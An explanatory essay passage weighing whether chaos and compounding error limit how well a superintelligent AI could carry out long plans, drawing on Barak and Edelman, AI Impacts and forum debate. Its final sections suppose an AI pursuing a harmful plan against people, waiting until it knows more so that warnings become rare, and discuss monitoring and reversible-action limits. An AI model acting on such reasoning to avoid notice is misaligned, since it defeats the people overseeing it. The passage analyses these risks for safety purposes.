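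AI Impacts' *AI Safety Arguments Affected by Chaos* (2023) accepts part of their argument. Finding good rules of thumb for a chaotic system takes skill, so the skill needed for the best possible performance does not necessarily fall as the horizon grows, but the benefit of additional intelligence does. AI Impacts concludes that the gap between an AI and a person may be smaller than expected, but that the argument does not show it is close to zero.

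#### Trends, feedback and contests

In the LessWrong discussion of Barak and Edelman's essay, one critic objected that it misapplies chaos theory. In the usual chaotic system, the state stays within a bounded region and all information about the starting point is eventually lost. Wealth and technology have no nearby upper limit, and both have grown for a long time without settling into a fixed pattern. A planner can therefore work back from slow, predictable trends to the choices it has to make now. Barak answered that simple methods predict those trends about as well as complicated ones, and that the rest is noise. Both points can hold. A farmer can plan for winter without forecasting the weather on a particular day, but this gives him no advantage over other farmers, who can do the same.

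In some chaotic systems, even the long-run averages shift unpredictably, according to AI Impacts' *Superintelligence Is Not Omniscience*, though a superintelligence might find patterns that people have missed.

A planner can often control what it can't predict, which is the stronger reply to the appeal to chaos. If a player could measure the pinball's position to within 0.1 mm and correct its path after every bounce, the error would never grow beyond about 0.5 mm, however long the game lasted. *Chaos Alone Is No Bar to Superintelligence* gives the example of a double pendulum, which swings chaotically but stays upright if its support vibrates fast enough. But control requires continual access to the system. AI Impacts notes that steering the weather would require changing the inputs every day. So chaos is a serious obstacle to a fixed plan that relies on a long chain of exact reactions, but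 much less of one to an agent that can keep correcting errors.

In a contest, a planner can also be unreliable and still beat its rival. Critics of Barak and Edelman argue that a small advantage can be enough, as when an army can forecast the weather one day further ahead than its enemy. Suppose two rivals each follow a plan of 1,000 steps, one with a 1% chance of a fatal mistake per step and the other with 2%. Both will almost certainly make a fatal mistake before finishing, but the more accurate one will outlast the other about two times in three, and that figure hardly depends on the length of the plans.

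A small lead matters most when a contest has many rounds and no single loss is final. A side with a 52% chance of winning each round has about a 90% chance of winning the majority of 1,001 independent rounds. If a single round decides the contest, the same side has a 48% chance of losing.

#### Learning to plan over years

Barak and Edelman also doubt that developers can easily train an AI to plan over long horizons. If an agent is rewarded only at the end and each action may lead to a dead end, as on the combination lock, the share of attempts it can learn from falls exponentially as H grows. AlphaZero, which taught itself chess and Go, could set the board back to any position and try another move, but an agent in the real world can't do this.

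AI agents have since learned to complete software tasks that take people a working day or more, so this obstacle was less restrictive than it might have seemed in 2022. But programmers can rerun code in seconds, while an AI that runs a company can't replay the last five years to see whether another strategy would have worked better.

### What a capable planner can change

A planner that knows it is fallible can choose plans with few decisive steps, leave itself ways to recover, gather information first and revise the plan as it goes. A plan of 1,000 steps with a 1% chance of error at each will almost certainly fail if every error is fatal. If only 50 steps are decisive and harmless tests catch 90% of the errors at those steps, the plan succeeds about 95% of the time.

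Now suppose that five of the 50 decisive steps involve situations for which no data exist, and that the planner has a 30% chance of error at each and can't test them beforehand. The chance of success drops to 16%. Perfecting the other 995 steps would raise it only to 17%. More thought helps with these five steps only if the planner can use it to infer the answer from what it already knows or to find a plan that avoids them.

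The planner also has to recognise decisive steps. It counts them using its own model, so it may prefer a plan whose dangers are missing from that model, like the robot arm's route across the hole.

The main uncertainty in this debate is how many steps of a plan lack data. Some forum writers hold that practical skill comes mostly from trying things, so an AI attempting something radically new will have no record to learn from. Others reply that existing experiments contain much that nobody has noticed, and that an AI could combine their results to get many new things right the first time. *Chaos Alone Is No Bar to Superintelligence* says there is no principled reason to assume that people have already found most of the world's regularities. This is a reason to be very uncertain about what an AI could do without practice, but it is not evidence that a particular untested plan would work.

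### Mistakes and safety

If a long plan needs real experiments, people have more chances to notice an AI working against them. Barak and Edelman suggest putting more effort into powerful systems with short horizons, which could also help monitor other AIs. But an AI's mistakes are only a partial safeguard. If a harmful plan has 100 steps that must all succeed, each with an independent 1% risk of failure, it fails 63% of the time. If people notice half of these failures before any harm occurs, they get a warning in 32% of attempts, while the plan succeeds in 37%.

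Warnings may also become rarer without the danger having fallen. An AI that expects to fail may wait until it knows more. Developers may train away only the mistakes they can see. An AI with an advantage only over short horizons can rely on short plans, and the argument from compounding error hardly applies to those.

The same errors affect the plans that people want an AI to carry out. An AI with no hostile goal might run a power grid using a policy that worked in every simulation, and still black out a region because the simulator left out how old equipment behaves. One forum writer fears that more capable systems will attempt more advanced work, where people can't recognise a mistake until it has done damage. Wide use adds to the risk. If 1,000 systems each have an independent 0.1% chance per year of causing an irreversible accident, the chance of at least one accident in a year is 63%.

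Restricting an AI to reversible actions would reduce the danger from both mistakes and hostile plans, because people would have time to undo the damage or stop the system. The restriction would also prevent the AI from doing any task that allows only one attempt.
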